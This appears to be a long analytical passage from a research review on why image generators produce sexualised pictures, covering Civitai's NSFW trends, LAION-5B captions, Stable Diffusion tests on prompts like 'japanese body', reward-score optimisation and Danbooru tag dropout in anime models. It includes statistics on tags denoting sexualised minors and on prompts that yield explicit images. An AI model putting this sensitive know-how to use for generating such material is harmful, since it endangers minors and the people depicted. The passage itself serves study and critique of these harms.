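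NSFW tags were only weakly correlated with the character and entertainment theme. Of the images in the theme, 77% had an NSFW tag, compared with 66% of the rest. There was almost no connection among models, where 16% of those in the theme had an NSFW tag, compared with 18% of the others. Sexual content was widespread on Civitai whatever the style, and removing every anime picture would have left much of it.

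The most popular downloads show a similar pattern. Wagner and Cetinic list the 30 adapters and similar add-ons that users had downloaded most often by January 2025. Ten of them prevent faults such as badly drawn hands, and six, judging by their names, are explicitly sexual. Two of those six have the tag "anime", and three mention realism in their names or tags.

The anime share may have grown since 2023. *ImageGem* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) collected about 242,000 adapters from Civitai between September 2023 and January 2025. Of these, 41% were based on the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 31% on Pony, a model trained mainly on anime, cartoons and similar drawings. The base model is only a rough guide to style, since Pony can produce realistic pictures with the right additions. *ImageGem* also screened its pictures and prompts for safety, so it can't be used to estimate the NSFW share.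 The claim that most of Civitai's images are sexualised anime remains unproven for the period after 2023, and testing it would require labelling a random sample of images for both anime style and sexual content.

### Do likes and tips drive the trend?

Wagner and Cetinic suggest that the site's rewards reinforce the rise in NSFW content. Users who see that sexual pictures do well have a reason to post more of them. This leads others to make more sexual models, which make such pictures easier to produce. Creators may also add popular tags such as "girl" and "sexy" to help people find their models, although Civitai doesn't disclose how tags affect a model's visibility.

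Wei and colleagues compared the average response to NSFW and other content. These figures use the site's own NSFW labels.

| | NSFW | Other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads per model | 3,843 | 1,156 | 3.3 |
| Favourites per model | 569 | 177 | 3.2 |
| Tips per model, in Buzz | 70.3 | 36.5 | 1.9 |
| Views per image | 1,030 | 867 | 1.2 |
| Favourites per image | 3.09 | 1.89 | 1.6 |
| Tips per image, in Buzz | 0.55 | 0.36 | 1.5 |

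The payments are tiny. At 1,000 Buzz to the dollar, the average NSFW picture earned about a twentieth of a cent in tips, and the average NSFW model about seven cents. Bounties pay more, but Ghosh and colleagues found an average of $6.00 for NSFW requests and $5.30 for others, a small difference given how widely individual payments varied. If rewards shape what people make on Civitai, attention is a more plausible motive than income for most people.

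A simple calculation shows what attention could do. Suppose that users adjust what they post in proportion to the favourites each kind of picture receives. The ratio of NSFW to other pictures then grows by the same factor in every round:

new ratio = 1.63 × old ratio

If NSFW and SFW images start in equal numbers, the NSFW share rises to 62%, 73% and 81% in three rounds. This closely resembles the real increase between late 2023 and mid-2024, but a fourth round would bring the share to 88%, and the real share stopped at about 80%. Favourites could therefore explain a rise of this size, but something else must have limited it. Many users may have no interest in posting sexual pictures, whatever others like.

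The averages don't prove the loop exists. NSFW models may get more downloads because their makers are more skilled or because the models have been online longer, and the comparison adjusts for neither. A direct test would follow individual creators to see whether those whose sexual pictures did well later posted more of them.

Wei and colleagues also report that NSFW creators, defined as people with at least three NSFW images, have more followers. Someone who has posted 500 pictures is far more likely to reach that threshold than someone who has posted four, and is likely to have more followers anyway. The result may therefore reflect how active people are as much as what they post.

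### People who came because other services refused them

De Rosa Palmini and colleagues raise an objection to their own findings. Services such as DALL·E and Adobe Firefly have strict rules on NSFW content, so people who want to make it may move to open models and gather on sites like Civitai. Civitai's pictures would then be weak evidence of what users of image generators want in general.

A small minority of the people who use other image generators could supply all the users of a site like Civitai. ChatGPT's new image generator was tried by 130 million people in its first week or so. If 1% of them had looked for a service that makes sexual pictures, that would have been 1.3 million people, about 25 times as many as had posted a picture on Civitai by mid-December 2023.

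De Rosa Palmini and colleagues reply that Civitai's rapid growth shows it is no longer limited to a small, specialised group. Daily uploads rose from about 13,400 in September 2023 to more than 120,000 in late June 2024. But this doesn't answer the objection, because a site can grow quickly by attracting more people with the same interest, and the NSFW share rose during the same months.

The demand, though, comes from more than a few obsessives. In Ghosh and colleagues' data, the most active fifth of requesters posted 49% of the NSFW bounties and 53% of the other bounties, so requests for sexual material were spread slightly more evenly among users than other requests.

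Self-selection and the feedback loop both predict a rising NSFW share, and both may contribute to it. If rewards change people's habits, users who joined in early 2023 should have been posting a larger proportion of sexual pictures by late 2024 than when they joined. If the site mostly attracts new people who already want such pictures, earlier members' habits should stay much the same while newcomers raise the average. Researchers could check this because the data include dates and either usernames or anonymous user codes, but none of the four studies reports such a comparison.

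### Civitai after 2024

The monthly series ends in December 2024, and the bounty data end a month later. The most recent large count, by Wang, Xu and Lin, runs to May 2026. It covers 23,947 models from eight sites, including 10,678 on Civitai, and 76% of all the models were for sexual or nude content. That percentage isn't comparable with the earlier ones, because the researchers found the models by searching for 99 terms such as "NSFW" and "nudify", and counted copies on different sites separately.

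Their collection is more useful for its mix of styles. About a third of the sexual models were for realistic pictures. Among models whose base was known, 36% were built on Illustrious, an anime-focused family of models. Early Stable Diffusion versions and Pony followed with about 22% each, so anime-oriented bases had a majority in this sample. The sample covers only models that advertise restricted uses, however, and use may be concentrated in a few of them. The most popular, an Illustrious checkpoint with "NSFW" in its name, had 19 million downloads.

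People kept uploading new models of this kind to Civitai after it tightened its rules in April 2025. Wang, Xu and Lin counted 451 that month and 446 in May. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that a payment processor dropped Civitai, which stopped taking credit cards for Buzz and new memberships on 23 May 2025. The effect on what people made is unknown.

A larger change followed in April 2026. According to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*, pressure from payment companies led Civitai to keep only safe-for-work material on the original site and move the rest to a sister site, Civitai.red. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* shows that the second site is operating and that Buzz is still used as a reward. Repeating the earlier counts on the original site alone will show a steep fall in the NSFW share, even if users' habits haven't changed.

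## LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion: sexualised images nobody asked for

On Civitai it is often unclear whether a user asked for a sexual picture. Researchers can remove that doubt by writing the prompts themselves. They give a general model a prompt with nothing openly sexual in it, generate many pictures and count the sexual ones. Most such tests used early versions of Stable Diffusion, because anyone could run the models and inspect LAION-5B, the dataset behind them.

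### Captions from the web

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They collected images that came with an alt text, the description that a browser displays when it can't load a picture and that screen readers use for blind visitors. They dropped texts shorter than five characters and image files smaller than 5 kilobytes. Then they used CLIP, which turns texts as well as images into lists of numbers, to check whether each text fitted its picture:

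similarity = (image numbers · text numbers) ÷ (length of image list × length of text list)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Schuhmann and colleagues discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs that scored below 0.26. This removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion, of which 2.32 billion had English text.

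The filter tested only whether text and picture matched, so a pornographic picture with an accurate caption could easily pass. The LAION team labelled such pictures instead of removing them, and let users of the dataset decide whether to exclude them. LAION's classifier marked about 175 million images, or 3% of the dataset, as NSFW.

That percentage is rough. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), a later audit, cites LAION's report that the classifier was right on 96.1% of 3,000 hand-labelled images. At that error rate, it would mislabel about 228 million images across the whole dataset, more than it flagged. LAION's 2024 revision dropped 2,236 links to suspected child abuse material, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). Aubin and colleagues lost another 1.29 million images by keeping only LAION images that also appear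 in a "safe" version of that revision.

### Pornography behind ordinary words

The words attached to the sexual images matter more than the overall 3%. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) typed everyday words into the search page for LAION-400M, the predecessor of LAION-5B. They got images from pornographic websites for "aunty", "mummy", "Asian", "Indian" and "Latina", and even for "big" and "small".

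The search page ranked pictures by CLIP similarity, so CLIP might have caused the sexualised results. To check, Birhane and colleagues searched the captions directly for three words. They counted the matches that also had one of seven terms, such as "porn", "sex" or "hot", in the caption or web address, and looked up how LAION had labelled them.

| Word in caption | Matches | Share with a listed term | Of these, labelled NSFW by LAION |
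|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 34% | 1.4% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28% | 8.6% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16% | 9.9% |

Birhane and colleagues concluded that LAION's label was unreliable, but their own test was also crude. If it matched parts of words, "hot" would have matched every "photo" and "hotel", and "photo" is common in web addresses. LAION also had a middle label, "unsure", which covered more than half of the suspicious "Latina" pictures. The searches clearly show that pornography was attached to ordinary words for women, but the true shares may be well below those in the table.

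This is the caption problem described earlier: a model trained on such pairs may produce pornography from the plain prompt "Latina".

### Selecting for beauty

Stable Diffusion's developers first trained it on all the English pairs. They then continued with high-resolution images and with "LAION-Aesthetics v2 5+", a selection of pictures whose predicted aesthetic score was at least 5. The predictor is a weighted sum of the numbers that CLIP produces for a picture:

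score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Its makers fitted the weights to people's ratings. A picture's caption does not affect its score.

Such a filter could increase the share of sexualised pictures if raters liked glamorous portraits of women, or reduce it if they preferred landscapes and oil paintings. Schuhmann and colleagues describe one aesthetic selection of 120 million images but don't give its NSFW share, so its effect on the training data is uncertain. In the experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, fine-tuning on attractive pictures made a model's output less safe, which is a reason for caution.

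### "Japanese body"

In *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), Schramowski, Brack and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 the prompt "<country> body", as in "japanese body", for 50 countries. They generated 100 pictures for each country with the same settings and counted those in which NudeNet, a nudity classifier, detected exposed genitals.

More than 75% of the pictures for Japan counted as nude by this strict measure, against an average of 35% for all 50 countries. "Asian" gave similarly high results. Countries in Europe, Asia and Oceania had much higher rates than those in Africa or the Americas.

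Averaged across countries, more than a third of the pictures show genitals, so the word "body" must account for much of the nudity. Schramowski and colleagues chose the word because it was ambiguous. An image search might also return flags or charts comparing average body shapes. Their test shows what the model produces from an ambiguous prompt, and the rate for "a Japanese woman reading a newspaper" could be far lower.

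In *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP*, Becker, Wendler and colleagues (2025) repeated part of the test on SDXL-Turbo, a later and faster model from Stability AI. About 75% of the pictures for "Asian body" and 65% for "Japanese body" were explicit, compared with 20% for "Nigerian body" and 3% for "German body". The figures for Asia and Japan were high in both tests, but the rest of the ranking changed. In the first test, European countries had much higher figures than African ones.

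The same weights can also produce clothed people from the same prompt. Schramowski and colleagues extended the guidance method, in which the program pushes each step towards the prompt, by adding a push away from a list of unwanted subjects such as "sexual" and "nudity":

guided prediction = empty prediction + η × (prompted prediction − empty prediction − safety term)

The safety term comes from a third prediction, which the denoiser makes from the list of unwanted subjects. With a strong setting, nudity fell to 12% for Japan and 9.25% on average. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered sexual images from its training data, averaged 12% without this method.

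Schramowski and colleagues also assembled 4,703 prompts that real users had written. A text classifier rated only 1.5% of them as toxic, but 39% of the resulting pictures were inappropriate, including violence and self-harm. In the sexual category the figure was 35%. But the team found the prompts by searching for pictures that resembled terms such as "nudity", so these rates apply to risky prompts, not typical ones.

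### Women and men, Venezuela and Britain

Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, began with CLIP because Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses a CLIP text encoder to read prompts. They used standardised photographs of ten women displaying emotions, once in a black shirt and once in a bra. They then measured whether naming the emotion in a text, as in "angry woman" rather than "woman", shifted the text's association towards the clothed pictures and away from the undressed ones. The effect size d is the difference between the two groups' average associations, divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.8 counts as large.

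For strong anger, the effect was statistically significant in seven of nine CLIP models. The only one trained on LAION-400M had the largest effect in all six emotion tests, reaching 1.61 for sadness. ViT-L/14, the type whose text encoder Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses, had one of the smallest effects for strong anger (0.26, not significant). But it associated photographs of female doctors with sexual descriptions more than photographs of male doctors (d = 1.11). CLIP may therefore contribute to sexualised output, but the clothing experiment can't explain much of it in Stable Diffusion.

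Wolfe and colleagues also generated pictures from prompts that gave only an age and "girl" or "boy", 100 for each combination. They counted a picture as sexualised if an NSFW classifier put it in the porn, "sexy" or hentai class. By this measure, 42% of Stable Diffusion's pictures for "an 18 year old girl" were sexualised. The rate for "boy" prompts did not exceed 9% at any age. To check the classifier, two researchers labelled 200 pictures from an older generator, VQGAN-CLIP, and both found more of them sexualised than the classifier had. The check didn't include Stable Diffusion's pictures. "18 year old" is also a stock phrase on pornographic websites, which makes the prompt less neutral than it looks.

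Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) used plainer prompts, such as "a front-facing photo of a woman from Peru", in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*. They ran 136 prompts covering 27 countries on Stable Diffusion 2.1, with 50 pictures for each. They were studying other stereotypes and noticed the sexualisation when the model's safety filter began returning black squares.

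An NSFW detector gave pictures of men an average "sexy" score of 0.04 and pictures of women 0.26. Among women, the average was 0.77 for Venezuela, 0.73 for Colombia and 0.62 for Mexico, compared with 0.39 for India, 0.32 for the United States and 0.16 for Britain. The filter had blacked out 17 of the 150 pictures of Venezuelan, Colombian and Peruvian women, so the scores for Latin America would probably have been higher without it.

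These are scores, not shares of pictures, and there is an error in how they were calculated or described. The detector divides a total probability of 1 among five classes, but the averages for Colombian women in just two of them, 0.73 for "sexy" and 0.51 for "neutral", add up to 1.24. The ranking is easier to trust than the numbers because Ghosh and Caliskan also inspected the pictures. American and European women mostly appeared in headshots, while pictures of Latin American, Mexican, Indian and Egyptian women showed and accentuated breasts and hips.

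Women from Japan had the lowest score in their table of notable results, 0.13, which looks like a flat contradiction of the earlier finding.

| Model | Prompt | Result for Japan | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | "japanese body" | Over 75% nude | 35%, average of 50 countries |
| SDXL-Turbo | "Japanese body" | 65% explicit | 3%, "German body" |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | "a front-facing photo of a woman from Japan" | "Sexy" score of 0.13 | 0.16, Britain |

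The tests differ in model, wording and measure, so both results can be right. Together they rule out any general statement that Stable Diffusion sexualises Japanese women more than others, since it did so for only one phrase.

*When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (Schneider and Hagendorff, 2024) compared ten popular Stable Diffusion models, half of them from Civitai, using 24,000 generated pictures. The prompts asked for sexual, violent or otherwise sensitive scenes, so the results mostly measure how readily each model produced such scenes. Stable Diffusion 3, the newest model, produced the largest share of safe pictures, 55%, and a Civitai model called Epic Realism produced the smallest, 18%. The prompts did not specify race, and software classified 41% of the people in the pictures from sexual prompts as White and 8% as Black.

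### Reasoning from output back to training data

Schneider and Hagendorff noticed that 12% of the pictures of nude men had female genitals. They inferred that the training data contained far more nude women than men. This is plausible, but half of their models were trained further on Civitai users' own material, so the imbalance might not come from LAION.

A generated picture depends on the image dataset, the text encoder, the aesthetic selection, any fine-tuning and the generation settings. OpenAI trained the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a separate collection of 400 million image-text pairs that it never published. Comparing versions 1.4 and 2.0 doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, because version 2.0 also has a different text encoder. Ghosh and Caliskan don't blame the dataset alone, and suggest that the people who annotated images are another possible source of the sexualisation.

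Searching the dataset itself is the stronger method. Schramowski and colleagues retrieved the 100 pictures in LAION's English part closest to "japanese body" by CLIP similarity. About 90% showed explicit nudity, while the average for the 50 countries compared was 22%. Four of the five countries with the most nude pictures were Asian: Japan, Indonesia, Thailand and India. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, found that stereotypes in CLIP models also occur in a large dataset used to train such models.

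This makes the training data the most likely source of the Japanese result, but the match is loose. The 100 nearest pictures are the ones most like the phrase, so they are weak evidence about the other pictures of Japanese people in the dataset. The search also relies on CLIP, so any association between "Japanese" and nudity in CLIP could inflate both figures. *UnsafeBench* (2024) found that NudeNet, a nudity classifier, works less well on AI-generated pictures than on real ones, so the gap between 90% in the data and 75% in the output may mean nothing. Comparing the two rates across all 50 countries would be a better test than comparing them only for the country at the top.

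### Photographs or drawings?

Japan's figure may be high because the web has a lot of sexual anime and its captions often mention Japan, but none of these studies tests this. Schramowski and colleagues counted nude pictures without separating drawings from photographs, and Wolfe and colleagues added the hentai class to the photographic ones. LAION-5B's single NSFW score for each image doesn't distinguish drawings from photographs either.

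Researchers could first sort the sexual pictures captioned "Japanese" or "Asian" into drawings and photographs, and do the same with the model's output. If nearly all were photographs, the anime explanation would fail. If many were drawings, researchers would still need to train three otherwise identical models to prove that the drawings cause the association: one on all the data, one without the sexual drawings, and one without an equal number of sexual photographs with similar captions. If drawings are the cause, removing them should lower the nude rate for "japanese body" much more than removing the photographs does. Researchers would also need to test prompts that ask for a photograph, since sexual drawings might affect only drawn output.

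The evidence on whether drawings are responsible is mixed. Ghosh and Caliskan asked for a "photo" and got a low score for Japan, which fits that explanation, but they also used a different model and didn't mention bodies in their prompts. In SDXL-Turbo, however, "Asian" gave even more explicit pictures than "Japanese", although anime is specifically Japanese. Latin American women had the highest scores of all, although Latin America has no comparable tradition of sexual drawings, so ordinary photographs may well be enough to create such an association. Schramowski and colleagues attribute their result to the fetishisation of Asian women in Western countries and on the English-speaking internet.

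Nobody has shown that anime causes these models to sexualise Japanese or Asian women, so a developer who removed all anime from a general dataset for that reason would be acting on a guess.

### Preference scores and newer models

Developers now often improve an image generator with a reward model, a program that scores pictures and is meant to predict human preferences. They can use the scores to select training images, fine-tune the generator or pick the highest-scoring of several results. PickScore, a well-known example, was trained on the choices of website visitors who typed prompts and picked the image they preferred.

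*Bias at the End of the Score* tested what raises such scores. The prompts named a person's race and sex and an everyday activity, as in "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone". Three fast generators, SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α, each made a first picture. A program then repeatedly adjusted the random noise from which the picture started, each time in the direction that raised the score, without changing the generator's weights.

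With PickScore, the share of pictures that an NSFW classifier rated above "neutral" rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Bare skin increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. In some examples, a clothed woman gradually lost her clothes as the score went up. LAION's aesthetic score produced a similar gap between women and men on SD-Turbo. So did ImageReward, even though the people whose ratings trained it had also judged whether pictures were harmless.

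The increase includes mildly suggestive pictures, because anything above "neutral" counted. The increase may reflect the taste of the people who made the choices, associations already in CLIP, from which PickScore was built, or both. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports a related distortion, though attractiveness is not the same as sexualisation.

Optimising for a score can also reduce sexualised images. Becker and colleagues used the same method with a score that penalised resemblance to "an image showing sexual, nudity". In the version that worked best for the prompt "Asian body", explicit results fell from 75% to 10%. The effect therefore depends on what the score rewards, and a score for general appeal can increase sexualised images without anyone intending it. Both experiments changed the starting noise and not the model, so the effect of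 full fine-tuning could be much larger or smaller. A direct test would run the same everyday prompts on one model before and after its preference tuning.

Strict selection of training images doesn't remove the problem entirely either. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) asked people to rate pictures from generators that included F-Lite, a 2025 model trained on 80 million images, all labelled safe for work. Participants judged about 78% of the pictures free of nudity and sexualisation. Both generators in the paper's examples produced some nudity. Pictures of both men and women received higher NSFW ratings when the prompts were negatively worded, while pictures of women from neutral prompts tended to look less sexualised. The quality of F-Lite's "safe" labels is unknown, so its training set may have included some sexualised pictures.

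These rates are far above the roughly 1% that Friedrich and colleagues measured for harmless prompts, most of which probably had little to do with bodies or beauty. The recent tests cover open models that researchers can run themselves. Large commercial services block some prompts and check pictures before showing them, so their users may see far fewer sexualised images than the underlying model would produce.

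## Danbooru and the anime models trained on it

Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on billions of web pictures with unreliable labels, so researchers can seldom tell which pictures led to a sexualised result. Tracing the source is easier for anime models, because many of them were trained largely on pictures from one website, Danbooru, whose users rate each picture for sexual content and tag what it shows. The developers of one such model, Illustrious, have also described how they turned those tags into captions.

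### A site where fans describe the pictures

Danbooru is an image board, a site where users upload and label pictures. It opened in May 2005 and had more than 10 million images by December 2025, most of them anime-style drawings. Users copied many of these from artists' pages on Twitter and on Pixiv, a Japanese illustration site. The operators allow bulk downloads, and volunteers have packaged the collection for machine learning several times. *Danbooru2021* (Anonymous, the Danbooru community and Gwern Branwen, 2022) covers 4.9 million images with 162 million tags, about 33 per image. Nyanko Devs' *Danbooru2026* has more than 11 million images.

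The tags name the series, the characters, the artist and whatever is visible, and the site defines them precisely. According to *danbooru wiki 2026*, a copy of those definitions, "twintails" applies only when all of a character's hair is gathered into two bunches. Stockings that reach the thigh and stockings that stop just above the knee have separate tags. Once a picture has 30 tags, the site automatically removes the label marking it as needing more.

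Such lists are far more informative than most captions from the web, and *Danbooru2021* predicted that text-to-image models would benefit greatly from them. If a model learns from tags such as "red dress, umbrella, rain, from behind", a user can type those tags to get images that match them. Tags for sexual acts and body parts work the same way.

The tag vocabulary has gaps, though. Park, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Illustrious*, report that their model could draw a sword or stained glass but struggled with "covering wound with left hand", because the tags rarely describe such specific actions. The tags also don't record which of two characters is holding the sword. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* notes that the site has many sexually explicit terms and comparatively few for nature or art history.

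### How much is sexual, and how much is female

Danbooru allows pornography and requires uploaders to rate each picture. It used to have three ratings: "safe", which included swimsuits; "questionable", for nudity and very suggestive pictures; and "explicit", for pornography. By the end of 2022, it had replaced "safe" with "general" and "sensitive". The counts below come from the tag list of *wd v1 4 moat tagger v2*, a program that tags anime pictures automatically. They add up to 5.9 million images, about as many as the site had at that time.

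| Rating | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General | 807,858 | 13.7% |
| Sensitive | 3,771,700 | 63.8% |
| Questionable | 769,899 | 13.0% |
| Explicit | 560,281 | 9.5% |

The "sensitive" share is probably inflated. Under the three-rating system, 77% of images were "safe", almost exactly the sum of the first two rows. Most older "safe" pictures seem to have become "sensitive" when the site changed its system, whether or not they were suggestive.

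Depending on the threshold, 9.5%, 22.5% or 86% of the collection is sexual. On Civitai, 80% of users' pictures are rated above PG, but comparing the figures doesn't show whether those users post more or less sexual material than anime models learn from. The two sites use different scales, and many of Civitai's pictures come from models that imitate photographs.

The gender tags are less ambiguous. "1girl", the tag for a picture with one female character of any age, appears on 71% of images, "multiple girls" on 19%, and "1boy" on 15%. A picture should have only one of the first two tags, so about 90% of the collection shows at least one female character. "Breasts" appears on 39% of images and "large breasts" on 18%.

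Part of this imbalance comes from what fans like to draw. Touhou, a series of shooting games with a large cast of girls and almost no male characters, had 1.04 million pictures on the site in spring 2026, or about 9% of the total. Uploaders then choose which drawings to copy to the site. The tag counts don't show how much artists' and uploaders' preferences each contribute, but a model trained on the collection learns their combined result.

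### From NovelAI to Illustrious

NovelAI, an American subscription service for writing stories, added an image generator in October 2022 and said on Twitter that it had used Danbooru for training. Danbooru's operators replied that they had no connection with the company and didn't condone what it was doing. Open models followed, most of them fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion XL, a general model from Stability AI. Park and colleagues list several that take tags as prompts, including Animagine XL 3.1, trained on 2.1 million images, and Kohaku XL Zeta, trained on 8.4 million.

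Illustrious became the starting point for many other models, including NoobAI. Adapters made for its first version still work with later versions, so training choices for one model can affect thousands of files made by other people. Pony Diffusion, the main rival to Illustrious on Civitai, is less clearly a Danbooru model because it was also trained on cartoons and similar drawings.

Park and colleagues describe four versions of Illustrious.

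| Version | Training images | Passes through the data | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.5 million | 20 | Tags |
| 1.0 | 10 million | 8 | Tags |
| 1.1 | 12 million | 4 | Tags and sentences |
| 2.0 | 20 million | 2 | Several per image, in tags and sentences |

The 20 million images include AI-generated pictures and some drawings at more than one size. They can't all be different Danbooru drawings, because the public copies of the site had only a little over 8 million at the time.

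The team removed very little. They dropped pictures smaller than 768 by 768 pixels, a few enormous ones, and those more than ten times as long as they were wide. They kept most comics and crude drawings, which other developers often discard, and relied on captions to distinguish good pictures from bad ones. Each caption listed, in order, the number of people, the characters' names, the rating, the general tags, the artist, a quality label and the period. The quality label was based on Danbooru users' votes, with the top 8% of pictures labelled "masterpiece" and the bottom 8% "worst quality".

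Quality labels of this kind could bring in sexual content by accident. "Masterpiece" is the most common phrase in Civitai's prompts, and most people who type it presumably just want a good picture. But if Danbooru's users give sexual drawings more votes, a model will learn to associate the word with sexual drawings too. If explicit pictures made up 10% of the collection but 25% of the "masterpiece" group, for example, they would be two and a half times as common among the pictures the model learns the word from as in the collection overall.

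Park and colleagues noticed that scores varied with the rating and the date, and began ranking pictures by percentile within a moving window. This would remove the problem if each picture was ranked only against others of the same rating, but they don't say whether it was.

### "1boy, doctor"

The surplus of female characters made Illustrious 0.1, the first version, worse at drawing men. Park and colleagues give the example of the prompt "1boy, doctor, masterpiece, looking at viewer", which it handled badly.

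The example may have a second cause, because "doctor" on Danbooru is a character's name as well as a profession, and the model had only one word for both. If most pictures with the tag showed the character, the model would have had trouble drawing an ordinary doctor even if the collection had equal numbers of men and women. A cleaner test would have used several professions without this double meaning, each with "1boy" and "1girl".

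To address this, the team removed vague annotations and added generated pictures with fuller captions, rather than deleting pictures of women to even out the numbers. They show a later picture in which the model gets the prompt right. One example before and one after isn't enough to tell how often the early version failed, or how much of the improvement came from the captions rather than the extra pictures.

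### Tag dropout

Developers of tag-based models often delete some tags at random during training, a technique called tag dropout. It keeps a model from memorising exact lists, and it prepares the model for users who type only a few words. One step of training works like this:

1. The program picks a picture and its tags, for example a nude adult on a beach with the tags "1girl, beach, sunset, nude".
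2. It deletes some of the tags at random. This time "nude" is one of them.
3. It trains the denoiser on the picture with what is left of the caption, "1girl, beach, sunset".
4. The next time the picture comes up, the program deletes a different selection.

Step 3 creates the caption problem described earlier, even though the original tags were complete. After training on many such examples, the model sometimes draws a nude for a user who typed only "1girl, beach, sunset".

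A rough formula gives the size of the effect. Let a be the share of nudes among pictures with the same harmless tags, and d the chance that dropout deletes every sexual tag from a nude. Among training examples whose captions look harmless, the share of nudes is then

a × d ÷ (a × d + 1 − a)

The rules for Illustrious allow an estimate of d. From version 1.0 onwards, the program cut captions to different lengths:

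- 30% of the time it kept 10 tags, or 30% of the list if that was more.
- 20% of the time it kept 15 tags, or 40% of the list if that was more.
- 10% of the time it kept six tags.
- 4% of the time it kept four.

If the full list survived in the remaining 36% of cases and the program treated all tags alike, it would have deleted every sexual tag from a nude with 33 tags, three of them sexual, about 21% of the time. If one picture in ten were a nude, nudes would then make up 2.3% of the examples with harmless captions, or 4.6% if each nude had only one sexual tag.

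Park and colleagues therefore exempted "provocative" tags from dropout. This sets d to zero in the formula, so the share of nudes with harmless captions also falls to zero. The method doesn't require removing any pictures from the dataset. Users who don't want sexual content can leave those tags out of the prompt or list them in the negative prompt. They can also add "general", the mildest of Danbooru's ratings, which the model learned along with the other tags.

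This method curates the data by describing images instead of removing them. In the formula for a service's sexual output, it should lower the rate at which plain prompts give sexual results. It doesn't lower the success rate of sexual requests, and may even raise it, because the model learns more precisely what each sexual tag means. It doesn't help a developer who wants a model that can't draw pornography at all.

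### How strong the evidence is

The reasoning is sound, but the published evidence for Illustrious is limited. Park and colleagues report that ordinary dropout sometimes led to provocative images, and that keeping the tags and controlling their use effectively prevented such images. They give no rates, do not list the exempted tags, and do not compare Illustrious with a model trained the same way but without the exemption. Their evaluations measure which pictures people prefer and how closely a drawn character matches the original.

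The team protected the names of characters and artists from dropout only part of the time, and the model sometimes drew specific characters that nobody had named. This supports the theory that details omitted from captions, even some of the time, become part of a model's default picture. Seshadri and colleagues' finding on gender supports it too.

A proper test would be expensive but simple. Developers would train two copies of a model on the same pictures, apply the exemption to only one, and give both the same thousand harmless prompts, with many random seeds for each. The difference in how often the two produced sexual images would show the effect of the exemption. A smaller fine-tuning run on a few hundred thousand drawings might be enough to detect it.

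Even if the exemption works, it depends on complete tags. Park and colleagues point out that some pictures on Danbooru have very few, and a nude without a nudity tag has the same effect as one that lost the tag to dropout. The rating is a useful backup because every upload must have one. According to *Danbooru2021*, uploaders who are unsure seem to choose "questionable", so rating errors probably lean towards caution.

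The method is likely to work better against nudity than against milder sexualisation. It is unclear whether the exempted tags included "large breasts". If they didn't, dropout would often have deleted the tag, and the model would have learned to associate the trait partly with "1girl". A drawing may also present a clothed woman as a sexual object through pose or framing but have no tag that anyone would call provocative. The model would then learn it as an ordinary way to draw a woman.

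### Danbooru's words in other people's adapters

Danbooru's vocabulary has also spread to models whose makers may never have used the site's pictures. Someone who trains an adapter on 100 images needs a caption for each, and usually generates them with a program called an auto-tagger. Popular training tools come with auto-taggers that were trained on Danbooru. A common alternative, CLIP Interrogator, compares each picture with a list of artists, materials and art movements, and writes full sentences.

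Adapter files often contain the captions from training, and Wagner and Cetinic used them to identify the tagger. In the file for one character adapter trained on 108 images, all 108 have the tag "1girl", 62 have "breasts" and 51 have "sword". Another file has sentences typical of CLIP Interrogator, about a woman in a black corset in front of a brick wall.

A study of the 40,000 most downloaded models on Civitai identified the type of tagger for about 11,000. More than 70% of these matched Danbooru's vocabulary (about 7,700 models, or roughly a fifth of the 40,000), and 14% matched CLIP Interrogator. The share among the rest is unknown. The method recognises only the vocabulary of the tags, so some makers may have copied them from Danbooru along with the pictures instead of using tagging software. Of the adapters made to depict real people, 42.6% included tags derived from Danbooru, although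 the site is mostly about drawn characters.

Among models with readable captions, about half had at least one tag from what Wagner and Cetinic classed as Danbooru's "sex" category. The tag "rape" appeared in 2.1%, and roughly 5.6% had tags that usually denote sexualised minors. Danbooru reserves these last tags for sexual or suggestive drawings of characters who look like young children, whatever age the story gives them. They appear on about 2% of pictures on the site.

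The percentages for models and for pictures aren't comparable, because one tagged picture is enough to count a whole model. This also makes the 5.6% sensitive to auto-tagger errors. If an auto-tagger wrongly gave one of these tags to one picture in 2,000, about 5% of adapters with 100 training pictures would have it by accident. But it is also possible that every model counted did learn from such drawings. Only the training pictures could show which is true, and makers rarely publish them. Knowing how often the tags occur in each file would help, since a tag on 80 pictures out of 100 is unlikely to be an error.

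Wagner and Cetinic conclude that auto-taggers embed the norms of niche online communities in new models and normalise sexualised depictions of minors. The captions are weaker evidence for this than they may seem, because an accurate sexual tag reflects the adapter maker's choice of a sexual picture, which would have shaped the adapter under any caption. By the logic of tag dropout, tagging the sexual content should even make it easier to avoid in generated images.

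CLIP Interrogator's vocabulary has no explicit sexual terms, so its caption for a nude may be only "an image of a woman". A model trained on captions with fewer explicit terms could therefore produce more sexual images that nobody requested.

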